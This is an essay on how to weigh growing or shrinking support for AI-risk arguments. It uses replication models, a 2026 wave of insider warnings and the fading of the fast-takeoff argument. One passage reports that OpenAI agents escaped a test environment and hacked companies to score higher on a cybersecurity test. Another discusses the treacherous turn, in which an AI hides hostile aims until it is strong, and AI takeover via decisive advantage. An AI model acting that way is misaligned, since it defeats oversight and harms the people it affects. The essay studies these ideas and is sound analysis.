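Counting the experiments that support a claim is more informative than counting the people who accept it. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2018) modelled how much more a reader should believe a hypothesis as results accumulate. Researchers in the model either test a new hypothesis or repeat a test of an old one. A hypothesis's tally is the number of published positive findings minus published negative ones.

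Consider a field where one new hypothesis in 1,000 is true. A test gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, so each positive finding has a likelihood ratio of 16. Out of 100,000 hypotheses, 100 are true. The first test gives positive results for 80 of these and for 4,995 false ones, so only 1.6% of the hypotheses with one positive finding are true. A second positive finding in a row raises the probability to 20%, and a third to 80%. McElreath and Smaldino also find that more than 80% of hypotheses with a tally of three or more are true in the full model, where journals publish every result except negative ones about new hypotheses.

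Weaker tests need more repetition. If a test gives a positive result for 60% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones, and many negative results go unpublished, a hypothesis needs a tally of at least five before it is more likely to be true than false. In the model, failed replications are usually more informative than successful ones, so a reader needs to know whether anyone would have published them.

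An adherent is much weaker evidence than a finding of this quality. If each adherent has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it takes about 17 independent adherents, and no opponents, to raise the probability of a hypothesis from one in 1,000 to one half. If adherents' opinions have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them count as at most ten independent ones, so they could never raise the probability much above 5%.

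The model also separates speed from the level reached. When researchers repeat tests more often, hypotheses reach a tally of three sooner, but the proportion of them that are true hardly changes. On that evidence alone, a hypothesis that reached three in two years deserves about as much confidence as one that took twenty.

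## Find out why people joined

In September 2026, a researcher's resignation post turned the idea that AI might kill everyone into national news in the United States within two days. Some of the people who spoke up may have learned something new. Others may have copied someone they trusted, or said aloud what they had thought for years. The surge's value as evidence depends on how common each of these reasons was, which view counts don't measure.

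### What happened in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had worked at OpenAI and then, for four months, at its rival Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

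Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the next day.

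By Wednesday afternoon Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, was describing a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had loudly supported beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the post's views at 142 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared its reach with that of two earlier resignations over safety:

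| Date | Who resigned | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | 142 million in about 36 hours |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. The argument did not become a hundred times sounder between February and September, so most of the difference in the posts' reach must have come from something else, such as recent events, the audience's mood or luck.

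Insiders had also spoken up together six weeks before Coxon did. *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from AI company employees, came out on 28 July with more than 1,100 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted governments to build the means to slow AI development in case that became necessary. "They don't want a pause," said Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). We can't tell from the letter how many signers shared Hubinger's 10%, but it shows that fear of losing control of AI was common inside these companies before Coxon posted.

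### Four explanations

| Why people joined | What we should then see | What the surge is worth |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | People who already knew the argument name a recent event that changed their minds | As much as the evidence, which outsiders can often inspect |
| Copying | People join after a prominent endorsement and give no reasons of their own | Little beyond the first endorsements |
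| An availability cascade | Belief follows exposure, and fades when the news moves on | Almost nothing, for or against |
| The end of preference falsification | People can show that they held the view earlier | As much as their private views were worth |

There was plenty of **new evidence**. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* lists what followed in the six days up to Coxon's post. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, and said it had built an "automated research intern". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's Millennium Prize result came out the day Coxon resigned.

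Some insiders do seem to have changed their minds because of events like these. Hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace "a shock" in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*.

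New evidence explains the public's reaction less well. The break-in had already been public for seven weeks, and Coxon's post reported no new experiment. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but worried about what competition would lead it to do later. Anyone can examine the break-in itself without counting who found it alarming. It is some evidence that capable systems will get round obstacles in ways nobody authorised, which matters for the shutdown argument. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

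Clark, Pachocki and the July signers can't have been copying Coxon, because they spoke up first. Hubinger was replying to Coxon, but he works on this question, and his figure was close to estimates others had already given. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from AI, and that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

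In Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders pointed out that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger. That may be a good reason for a senator to act, but an observer who has already counted Hubinger should not count Sanders's support as another judgement on the argument. Sanders wasn't a convert either, since he had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Cruz's reaction was more surprising, but it also came after the insiders' warnings and gives no sign that he examined the argument separately.

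In an **availability cascade**, repetition makes a claim more believable. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) says people drive the process by learning from what others appear to believe and by adjusting what they say in public to stay socially acceptable. Activists whom the paper calls "availability entrepreneurs" may try to start a cascade, sometimes with good results and sometimes with harmful ones.

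The audience in September was ready for a warning. Lichtenberg recounts that American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, around the time Sharma resigned. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who already resented AI companies for their electricity bills had a reason to share Coxon's accusation, whatever the truth about extinction. Chance may have mattered too, since an early boost from a few large accounts can decide which of two similar posts spreads.

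A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. American news media paid little attention to global warming until 1988, when a severe drought coincided with the climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to the Senate. One drought was weak evidence of global warming, but the planet was warming. Ten years later, a paper in The Lancet suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. The claim spread widely and vaccination rates in Britain fell, but it was false, and the journal eventually retracted the paper. Someone who saw only the growth in concern could not have told which claim was true. An availability cascade is therefore a reason to ignore the size of the surge, but not a reason to think the argument is worse.

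**Preference falsification** means misrepresenting your views in public because of social pressure. Coxon accused the industry of this, writing that senior people "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". The July letter may have made it easier to be honest. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it because it would help "establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An employee who has seen their chief executive's name on such a letter risks less by admitting the same worry.

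An endorsement made during a surge is better evidence if the person already held the view, because the surge can't have caused their belief. Imagine that 20 researchers at AI companies endorse the shutdown argument in one week. If they are all following the news and would have done so whether or not the argument is sound, their endorsements are not evidence for it. If they had all accepted it years earlier after examining it, with a correlation of 0.3 between their opinions, they count as about three independent people. If each independent endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, that would raise a reader's confidence from 20% to 46%. If only five had held the view earlier and the other 15 were followers, confidence would still rise to 39%. So it is more useful to establish that a few people already held the view than to collect many new endorsements.

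These figures assume that nobody was privately unconvinced. Social pressure can also silence people who aren't worried, especially in a workplace where the senior staff are worried, so they may stay quiet even after worried colleagues start speaking up. An anonymous vote would help detect both kinds of silence.

The surge was stronger evidence for some readers than for others. Someone who thought that AI researchers privately dismissed the danger had reason to change their mind considerably. A reader who had seen the July letter and knew Hinton's and Amodei's estimates learned little, except that a few named people such as Clark had changed their positions. For that reader, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 seems generous, and it would raise a probability of 20% to 23%.

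### What insiders know, and what they share

The best reason to give insiders extra weight is that they see things the public doesn't. Axios reports that AI companies use unreleased models weeks before anyone else and have early training data on future models months in advance. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that AI systems' awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Outsiders can check some of this later. If insiders become alarmed in June and a startling model comes out in August, they probably knew something the public didn't.

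But insiders at one company see much the same models. Axios describes Anthropic employees who watch AI improve all day, then spend their evenings and weekends discussing with like-minded people whether it will cure cancer or destroy humanity. Their opinions could be both well informed and highly correlated. Marks's remark about seniority is ambiguous for a similar reason. Senior staff may worry more because they see more, or because people who founded a safety-minded company or joined it early were already worried.

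Access to unreleased systems doesn't guarantee good judgement about them either. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*).

Critics go further and see the warnings as an industry narrative. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could raise a company's valuation, and dominant companies might welcome regulation that newcomers couldn't afford. Hubinger posted weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders were calling for restraint.

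Coxon's finances don't fit this account well. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Axios journalists told the critics that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over many months. The companies also had reason to keep quiet, because they feared an angry public would turn both parties against them.

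The commercial motive probably explains official statements better than Coxon's. Giving up money is good evidence that someone means what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because a whole workplace can be sincerely mistaken.

The July letter has a related weakness, because its 1,324 signatures are far from 1,324 separate opinions. The AI companies share an interest on this question, since each would benefit from a slowdown that also bound its competitors. That makes the agreement between these bitter rivals less striking than Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, found it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording.

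### People who stay to study an argument

Support can also build up over years as people who find an argument convincing keep studying it and everyone else leaves. Adherents sometimes point out that most people who have seriously engaged with the arguments for AI risk accept them. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length a post by the economist Philip Trammell, who explains why this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

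In Trammell's account, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How compelling the arguments seem to each person depends on their real strength plus a random error. Those who find them too weak leave, while the rest raise objections and hear a second round in reply. After a few rounds, most of those still listening are believers, because only people who found the early arguments compelling enough to stay heard the later ones.

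If 1,000 people hear the first step of a five-step argument, and 80% of the listeners at each step accept it and go on to the next, the number still persuaded falls to 800, 640, 512, 410 and finally 328. The 328 who accept the whole argument are 80% of those who considered the fifth step, but only 33% of those who heard the first.

Believers in this example also feel more secure than they should. The 672 people who left objected to different steps, and four fifths of the people who heard each step accepted it. Each objection therefore looks eccentric, even though two thirds of the original audience objected to some step.

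The share of starters who end up persuaded is therefore better evidence than the share of experts who agree. If an argument has five steps, and listeners accept each step 85% of the time when the argument is sound and 75% of the time when it is unsound, then 44% of starters would accept the whole of a sound argument and 24% the whole of an unsound one. Learning that a randomly chosen starter became an adherent therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.87, while the agreement of someone who has already reached the last step has a ratio of only 1.13.

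In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Raemon objected that the quality of the critics matters too. Over four years, Raemon had read replies to the arguments for AI risk and found the arguments more credible because many critics didn't seem to understand the main points. That is reasonable, but the same selection would also produce weak critics, because people who reject a claim in the first ten minutes seldom spend years improving their case against it.

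The forecaster Nuño Sempere criticized high estimates of AI risk in a 2023 post. One of his main complaints was that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into finding arguments against. One of his forecasting colleagues compared the situation to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders outnumber full-time opponents and have an answer ready for every common objection. A fair-minded visitor would be impressed whether or not Christianity is true. The colleague added that defenders of evolution had collected similar rebuttals to creationism, so the side with more prepared answers can also be the correct one.

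Selection affects individual conversations as well. Sempere had heard advocates say that every newcomer rejects the danger for a different reason, and that answering that one objection wins the person over. An advocate who has met all the objections is debating someone who has thought of one. A fair test would weigh all the objections together against the whole case. It also made Sempere suspicious that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to raise their estimates of the danger, since separating people from their usual surroundings makes them more receptive to false ideas as well as true ones. He still put the risk of catastrophe at around 10%, so he was objecting to confidence of 80% or more, not to concern about the risk.

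An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, replied that a large volume of argument for a view can't by itself count against it. People write many arguments for a claim when someone pays them to, but also when they have looked into it and found it to be true. To discount the arguments, a critic needs a model of what the arguers would have written if the evidence had been against the claim.

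The employee then offered such a model. MIRI's founders originally wanted to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and became worried only after examining their assumption that it would go well. Their first large donor, Peter Thiel, supported them when they were optimistic and withdrew within a few years, once they had become too gloomy for him. People in the much larger field of machine learning had financial and social reasons to deny that their work was dangerous.

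The principle is right. If an organisation would have produced fifty essays whether or not the danger was real, those essays are no evidence either way. The history is also some reason to think that MIRI's founders reached their view against their interests. It is weaker evidence about people who joined later, knowing what the organisation believed. Sempere's problem also remains, because a reader who has heard only one side's best work will probably feel more convinced than the full evidence would justify. Such a reader can correct for this by discounting that feeling and looking for the strongest objections from people who had no reason to stay in the field.

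The same selection applied to the insiders who spoke in September. Hubinger and Marks had built careers in AI safety, so they had already passed through many rounds of the argument. Clark's and Coxon's worries are more informative in this respect, because people don't usually need to believe in an AI catastrophe to take a job making models more capable.

### Questions for recent converts

A few conversations with people who have recently taken up an argument can help to separate these explanations.

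- **When did you first believe this, and did you write it down?** A dated forecast or an old email shows that the belief came before the surge. Memory alone is less reliable, since people like to think they saw things coming.
- **What surprised you, and what probability did you give before and after it?** Someone who moved from 5% to 15% after reading about the break-in has named evidence that others can inspect. Someone who can only recall hearing the warning everywhere probably joined an availability cascade.
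- **Had you heard the argument before, and why did it fail to persuade you then?** Anyone who knew Leike's warning in 2024 and accepted Coxon's in 2026 should be able to say what had changed.
- **What would it have cost you to say this a year ago, and what does it cost you now?** If the cost has fallen and the belief is old, the person is revealing a view. If it has become costly to disagree, new endorsements deserve less weight.
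- **Who started studying the argument with you and gave it up?** Ask for names and for the step at which each person stopped, then talk to them, because a survey of the field will have missed them.

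## Find out why people left

Around 2010, many people who worried about AI expected a small team to build a system that would go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks, before the world was ready for it. By 2025, few AI safety researchers took this scenario seriously. Steven Byrnes, who still does, writes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that his colleagues no longer ask whether it is true and laugh that anyone used to believe it.

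An argument that has lost nearly all its supporters looks as if someone refuted it. In this case, enough participants wrote down their reasons that a reader can check whether this happened.

### What the jump was for

The most detailed version is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book that year, and her notes in *Superintelligence 6* set out Bostrom's model of how fast AI might get there:

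rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected human-level AI to attract money and people, which would increase optimization power. The system would later reach "crossover", when most of the improvement came from its own work, so each gain sped up the next. Recalcitrance might also fall, because the system could read the whole internet or its owners could buy far more hardware. Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate transition was likely.

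In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Adamczewski identified three parts of Bostrom's case that depended on a jump. One was that a single AI system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. That is hard if rivals are only slightly behind. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries.

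Another was that people could not solve the problem by trial and error. If AI improves gradually, engineers can learn from small accidents, but after a jump the first serious failure might be too severe to recover from. The third was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI with hostile aims behaves well while it is weak and acts on them once nobody can stop it. Without a jump, people would probably first catch less capable systems trying to deceive them.

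Bostrom's *Superintelligence* allows for a leading project to gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff. Other parts of the book don't depend on any sudden jump in capability. For example, the shutdown argument works the same way however slowly people develop AI.

### How the argument lost its place

By 2019 the prominent arguments for worrying about AI were no longer much like Bostrom's. Adamczewski described Bostrom's argument as combining misaligned AI, a jump in AI capabilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. Christiano and Grace kept the misalignment and dropped the jump. In their version, AI systems with the wrong goals spread through the economy, and human values gradually lose their influence over the future. Other writers dropped the misalignment too, and warned that people might misuse AI, that it might make war between great powers more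 likely, or that competition might erode the things people value. Adamczewski thought these dangers were rarely existential in scale, so these arguments usually lacked the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. He also noticed that the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Oxford institute Bostrom founded, at first found the classic arguments convincing. By the time of his interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he had serious doubts. He saw no clear reason to expect a huge jump in ability in one system. AI had been taking over human tasks a few at a time, so the first system able to do everything a person can would probably appear in a world already full of AI that outperformed people at most things. Any deep safety problem should have caused smaller failures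 before that system appeared.

Garfinkel also raised objections unrelated to speed. Bostrom had argued that most possible goals would give an AI reasons to seek power. Garfinkel replied that most possible aeroplane designs leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects to board such a plane, because engineers do not choose designs at random.

Garfinkel was not much happier with the replacement arguments, many of which amounted to a couple of recent blog posts. He would not have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending based on those alone, though he still wanted the field of AI safety to grow. Lempel and colleagues add that very few sceptical experts had written a point-by-point rebuttal of the classic arguments. The jump had therefore gained and lost support with very little published examination on either side.

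There was some evidence against the jump itself. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), Burden and colleagues cite a historical study by AI Impacts which suggests that sudden leaps in technology are rare, and Christiano's point that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, especially when many people are trying to build it. But they conclude that the case for catastrophe never strictly needed a jump. They also warn that AI could suddenly become much better at deception even if its other abilities improved gradually, so the treacherous turn would still be possible.

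### Does a change of argument count against the old one?

Philip Trammell's essay on why believers stay and doubters leave set off an online debate about this shift. One commenter asked why researchers would have changed the old arguments if they were sound. The commenter expected good arguments to be refined, and thought many of the new arguments were too different to be refinements. Someone else replied that describing a problem Bostrom did not discuss is not evidence against the problems he did discuss. Another participant suspected that different people were now writing the arguments. The first commenter answered that newcomers would have used the old arguments too if they had found them convincing.

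Part of the disagreement was over classification. "Inner alignment" is the problem that training may leave an AI with a different goal from the one its designers intended. One side called this a refinement of Bostrom's argument and the other called it a separate problem. They also disagreed about whether the book relied on a jump. In a comment on Adamczewski's essay, another reader suggested that the group's boundaries had moved. Some people in 2010 surely feared that criminals or governments would misuse AI, but by 2019 they were part of the community whose arguments Adamczewski was comparing.

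The shift alone is weak evidence, because researchers in a growing field look for new things to write about whether or not the old arguments were right. If such a field had a 90% chance of changing its arguments when the old ones were unsound, and an 80% chance when they were sound, the change would lower a reader's confidence in the old arguments from 50% to 47%.

Adamczewski names Christiano and Grace as the main promoters of the version without a jump, but neither had ever accepted the version with one. In October 2014, Grace wrote that she did not think the argument for a fast takeoff held. Christiano wrote the same month that the kind of abrupt change that could hand one company a decisive advantage was "not too likely". Their views became prominent without changing, so their part of the shift in support was a change in composition. Garfinkel did change his mind, and he gave his reasons.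 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and did more than anyone to popularise the jump, was still arguing with Christiano about it in 2021, in a discussion the two published.

To settle the dispute, someone would have to list the people who endorsed the jump in 2014 and find out what each of them believed five years later. If most had given it up and named the same flaw, the commenter who saw the shift as a bad sign would be right. If most still believed in it but newcomers outnumbered them, someone would have to ask the newcomers whether they had read the old argument. Only rejections by those who had read it should count against it.

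Even a careful list might miss people. Another reader of Adamczewski's essay had the impression that many people who worked on the jump thought it less than 50% likely, and prepared for it because the stakes were so high. Someone whose estimate fell from 20% to 5% might well change jobs without ever having been an adherent.

### Four causes of decline

People can abandon an argument because someone refutes it, a better version replaces it, one of its predictions fails, or interest or funding runs out. Only refutation and failed predictions bear directly on whether the argument is true.

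In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one group could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI developed gradually. A few months later he realised that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explained the flaw, recommended leaving his post out of a review of the year's best, and presented an improved version. Authors seldom want to find mistakes in their own work, so a retraction like this is strong evidence against the argument but, as with Kempe's proof, much weaker evidence against the conclusion.

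People can leave an argument for a better version without thinking any less of the original. A researcher who can make the case for AI risk without assuming a jump has no reason to spend time defending that assumption, even if they still think a jump is quite possible. Their leaving is therefore not evidence against the old version.

Thinking a jump is less likely also weakens the conclusion less if catastrophe could happen without one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the first AI systems able to take control have goals that conflict with ours and that, if they do, catastrophe follows 80% of the time after a jump and 25% of the time without one. Someone who thinks a jump is 50% likely should put the chance of catastrophe at 21%. If they lower the chance of a jump to 20%, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 14%. Someone who had considered only catastrophes that follow a jump would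 have gone from 16% to 6%.

Failed predictions account for some of the decline. Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the internet. In 2014, a commenter on Grace's notes asked why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of it before reaching human level. Language models did train on much of the internet long before they could do everything people can, so one of Bostrom's reasons to expect progress to speed up at human level no longer holds.

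The investment in AI also fits gradual progress better, because companies would have had less reason to spend so much if AI were going to be unimpressive until the last moment. But a safety researcher who made this point in reply to Byrnes put the likelihood ratio at only about two to one in favor of gradual progress. Someone who had given a sudden jump a 50% chance would lower that to 33%, and someone who had given it 10% would lower that to about 5%.

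It can be hard to tell whether a prediction about sudden jumps in progress has failed. Yudkowsky complained that with enough freedom to choose the measure, someone can always find one on which progress looks smooth. The Go program built by Google's AI company DeepMind may have improved steadily for years, but everyone outside the company saw a sudden leap. Unless both sides agree in advance on what to measure and whose observations count, each can claim afterwards to have been right.

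If people are just as likely to lose interest in a sound argument as in an unsound one, their loss of interest is not evidence about whether the argument is sound. A participant in the debate over Trammell's essay thought that newly funded organisations wanted tangible results, and that recent graduates found the older, more theoretical problems unrewarding. Departures for reasons like these still leave fewer people who might find a flaw in the argument or repair one.

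If 100 people stop defending the jump, 60 might do so because they prefer the gradual version, 20 because they took other work, and 20 because of the investment in AI. The last 20 are all citing the same piece of evidence, so a reader who accepts the estimate of two to one should apply it once, not 20 times. Nobody has shown that a sudden jump is impossible, and replacement and newcomers seem to explain most of the decline in this case. Failed predictions seem to explain a smaller part, though the real mixture is unknown.

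### Automated AI research

Meanwhile, the idea that AI could speed up its own development has become respectable again. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

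The 25 people interviewed were not a sample of AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews were also about automated research, which prompted people to think of the danger, whereas people in the London survey had to think of it unprompted. The much broader group that Grace and colleagues surveyed found a similar feedback loop as plausible in 2023 as in 2016, so support for this part of the old argument may never have declined among AI researchers at large.

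Of the 25, those at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path from today's coding tools to AI that does research, and all of them reported regular discussions of the subject at work. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth and more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

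Company researchers said they were confident because they had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be false. But participants also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Academics have their own reasons to agree with one another, including a culture that rewards criticism and memories of broken promises about AI. An outsider can't tell from these interviews alone which group is misled more by its surroundings.

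Some of what worries these researchers is in Bostrom's book, and some of it is quite different:

| | The sudden jump | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | A small team with little computing power | Large companies with huge data centres |
| How it starts | A new kind of system suddenly works | Coding tools gradually take over researchers' tasks |
| Research needed to get from the first impressive system to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years, in Byrnes's estimate | Millions of person-years, in the *AI 2027* scenario as Byrnes describes it |
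| Warning | Almost none | A series of milestones, at least for people inside the company |

Automated AI research involves the same feedback loop as Bostrom's crossover, and the expected speed is often similar too. The safety researcher who replied to Byrnes expects a "slower takeoff" of between six months and a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. So some people who appear to have abandoned Bostrom's forecast still hold a version of it under another name.

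The idea of a decisive advantage has partly returned as well. The danger that whoever automates research first will pull away from everyone else came up in six of the interviews. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on that scenario, compares having true superintelligence to being the only country with nuclear weapons. Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to reserve more of their research-capable AI for internal use or for governments. If they do, progress that is gradual inside a company could look like a sudden jump to regulators and the public, as it did with Go. The company could still learn by trial and error, but outsiders would not be able to learn from its early mistakes.

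But most of the researchers' reasons for concern do not require a jump. The most common, given in 18 interviews, was that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. People raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

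Some of them also expect to see it coming. One company researcher started from data published by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. The researcher assumed that this length would keep doubling every four months, and guessed that it would reach 40 hours of human work after about five more doublings, or 20 months. Adherents of the sudden jump expected that progress could not be predicted this way.

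### Judging an argument at its low point

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as if they are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks that language models will never get there, and that someone will discover a much simpler design, closer to the human brain, that could learn to match a person while running on a single gaming graphics card. He admits that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake.

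He thinks such a design exists mainly because the human brain learns in a way that nobody has managed to reproduce, despite decades of work and billions of dollars. He gives wheels on suitcases as an example of a good idea that people overlooked for many years. He also doubts that language models will be much more than a useful tool in the search for the new design. If they do most of the searching, the jump he expects would begin within the gradual process his colleagues describe.

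The 95% is poor evidence against him if newcomers hear that the jump is a joke before they read the case for it. They would then be in a cascade of rejection, and a handful of people who had studied the argument and could name the step that fails would be stronger evidence than all of them. Remaining adherents need the same scrutiny, since a few people will keep defending almost any argument.

It also matters whether critics objected to the argument's logic or based their objections on the circumstances of the time. One of Grace's doubts about crossover in 2014 depended on circumstances. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, but its employees spend only 0.5% of their working time on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time and brings the next improvement only very slightly sooner, so the feedback is far too weak to matter. She added that if Google's products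 helped with nearly everything its employees did, the same 10% improvement might make them almost 10% more productive.

That objection weakens as AI takes over more of the work of AI research. A reader who dropped the whole argument when its support collapsed would have had no reason to keep checking how much of that work AI was doing. No similar change has yet helped the small-team version. It would become plausible again immediately if a design learned to match human abilities using one graphics card, but each year of steady, expensive progress makes it less likely.

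## Compare the case with the record of science

Individual examples from the history of science don't show how often views that are gaining support, or views held by small minorities, turn out to be right. Byrnes, by his own estimate, disagrees with more than 95% of his colleagues. People in that position often point out that geologists once laughed at continental drift, and their opponents can reply that physicists were right to laugh at cold fusion.

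An ideal study would list the scientific views of 1950, record how support for each changed over the next ten years, and check decades later which were right. Three large studies, of published experiments, medical treatments and research fields, each give part of the answer.

### Citations, treatments and funerals

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares papers' citation counts with the results of three projects that repeated published experiments. The projects chose experiments from leading journals by fixed rules, so nobody had picked out famous failures. The repeat produced a significant result for 39% of the psychology experiments, 61% of 18 in economics and 62% of 21 from Nature and Science. For 80 of the papers, experts had also bet in advance on whether the result would hold up.

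Among those 80, the papers that failed averaged 153 more citations than those that succeeded, a gap of about 16 a year. The gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. In a sample of later citations, only 12% mentioned that the result had failed.

The experts' bets predicted well which results would hold up, and did so much better than citations. The papers they doubted tended to have more citations. Bettors gain by being right, but someone who cites a paper gains little by checking it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that journals apply lower standards to interesting results, though their data can't show this.

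The gap in citations may not be general. In psychology alone it was small and not statistically significant, and a few very popular papers can greatly affect an average. It is safer to conclude that, among papers in leading journals, a high citation count is no reason to expect a result to hold up. A reader who wants expert opinion on an argument would do better to ask experts for predictions than to count citations.

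Adopting a treatment is a better sign of belief than citing a paper, because doctors who adopt a treatment rely on it. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice that doctors already used. The practice was no better than a lesser therapy in 146 cases (40%) and better in 138 (38%). The other 79 were inconclusive.

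Researchers are more likely to test practices that someone already doubts, so this doesn't mean that 40% of established medicine is useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices are useless, and trials cover 40% of the useless ones but only 6% of the others. Then 40 useless practices and 54 useful ones get a trial, and 43% of the trials end in a reversal. Still, the 146 cases show that trained people can adopt a treatment widely and watch its effects on their own patients without noticing that it does no good.

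New practices did better, beating the existing treatment in 756 of 981 articles (77%). But a new treatment usually gets a large trial only after passing smaller ones, and journals are more likely to publish successes, so new ideas in general will succeed much less often.

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this effect in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared the small fields each had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientist had not died.

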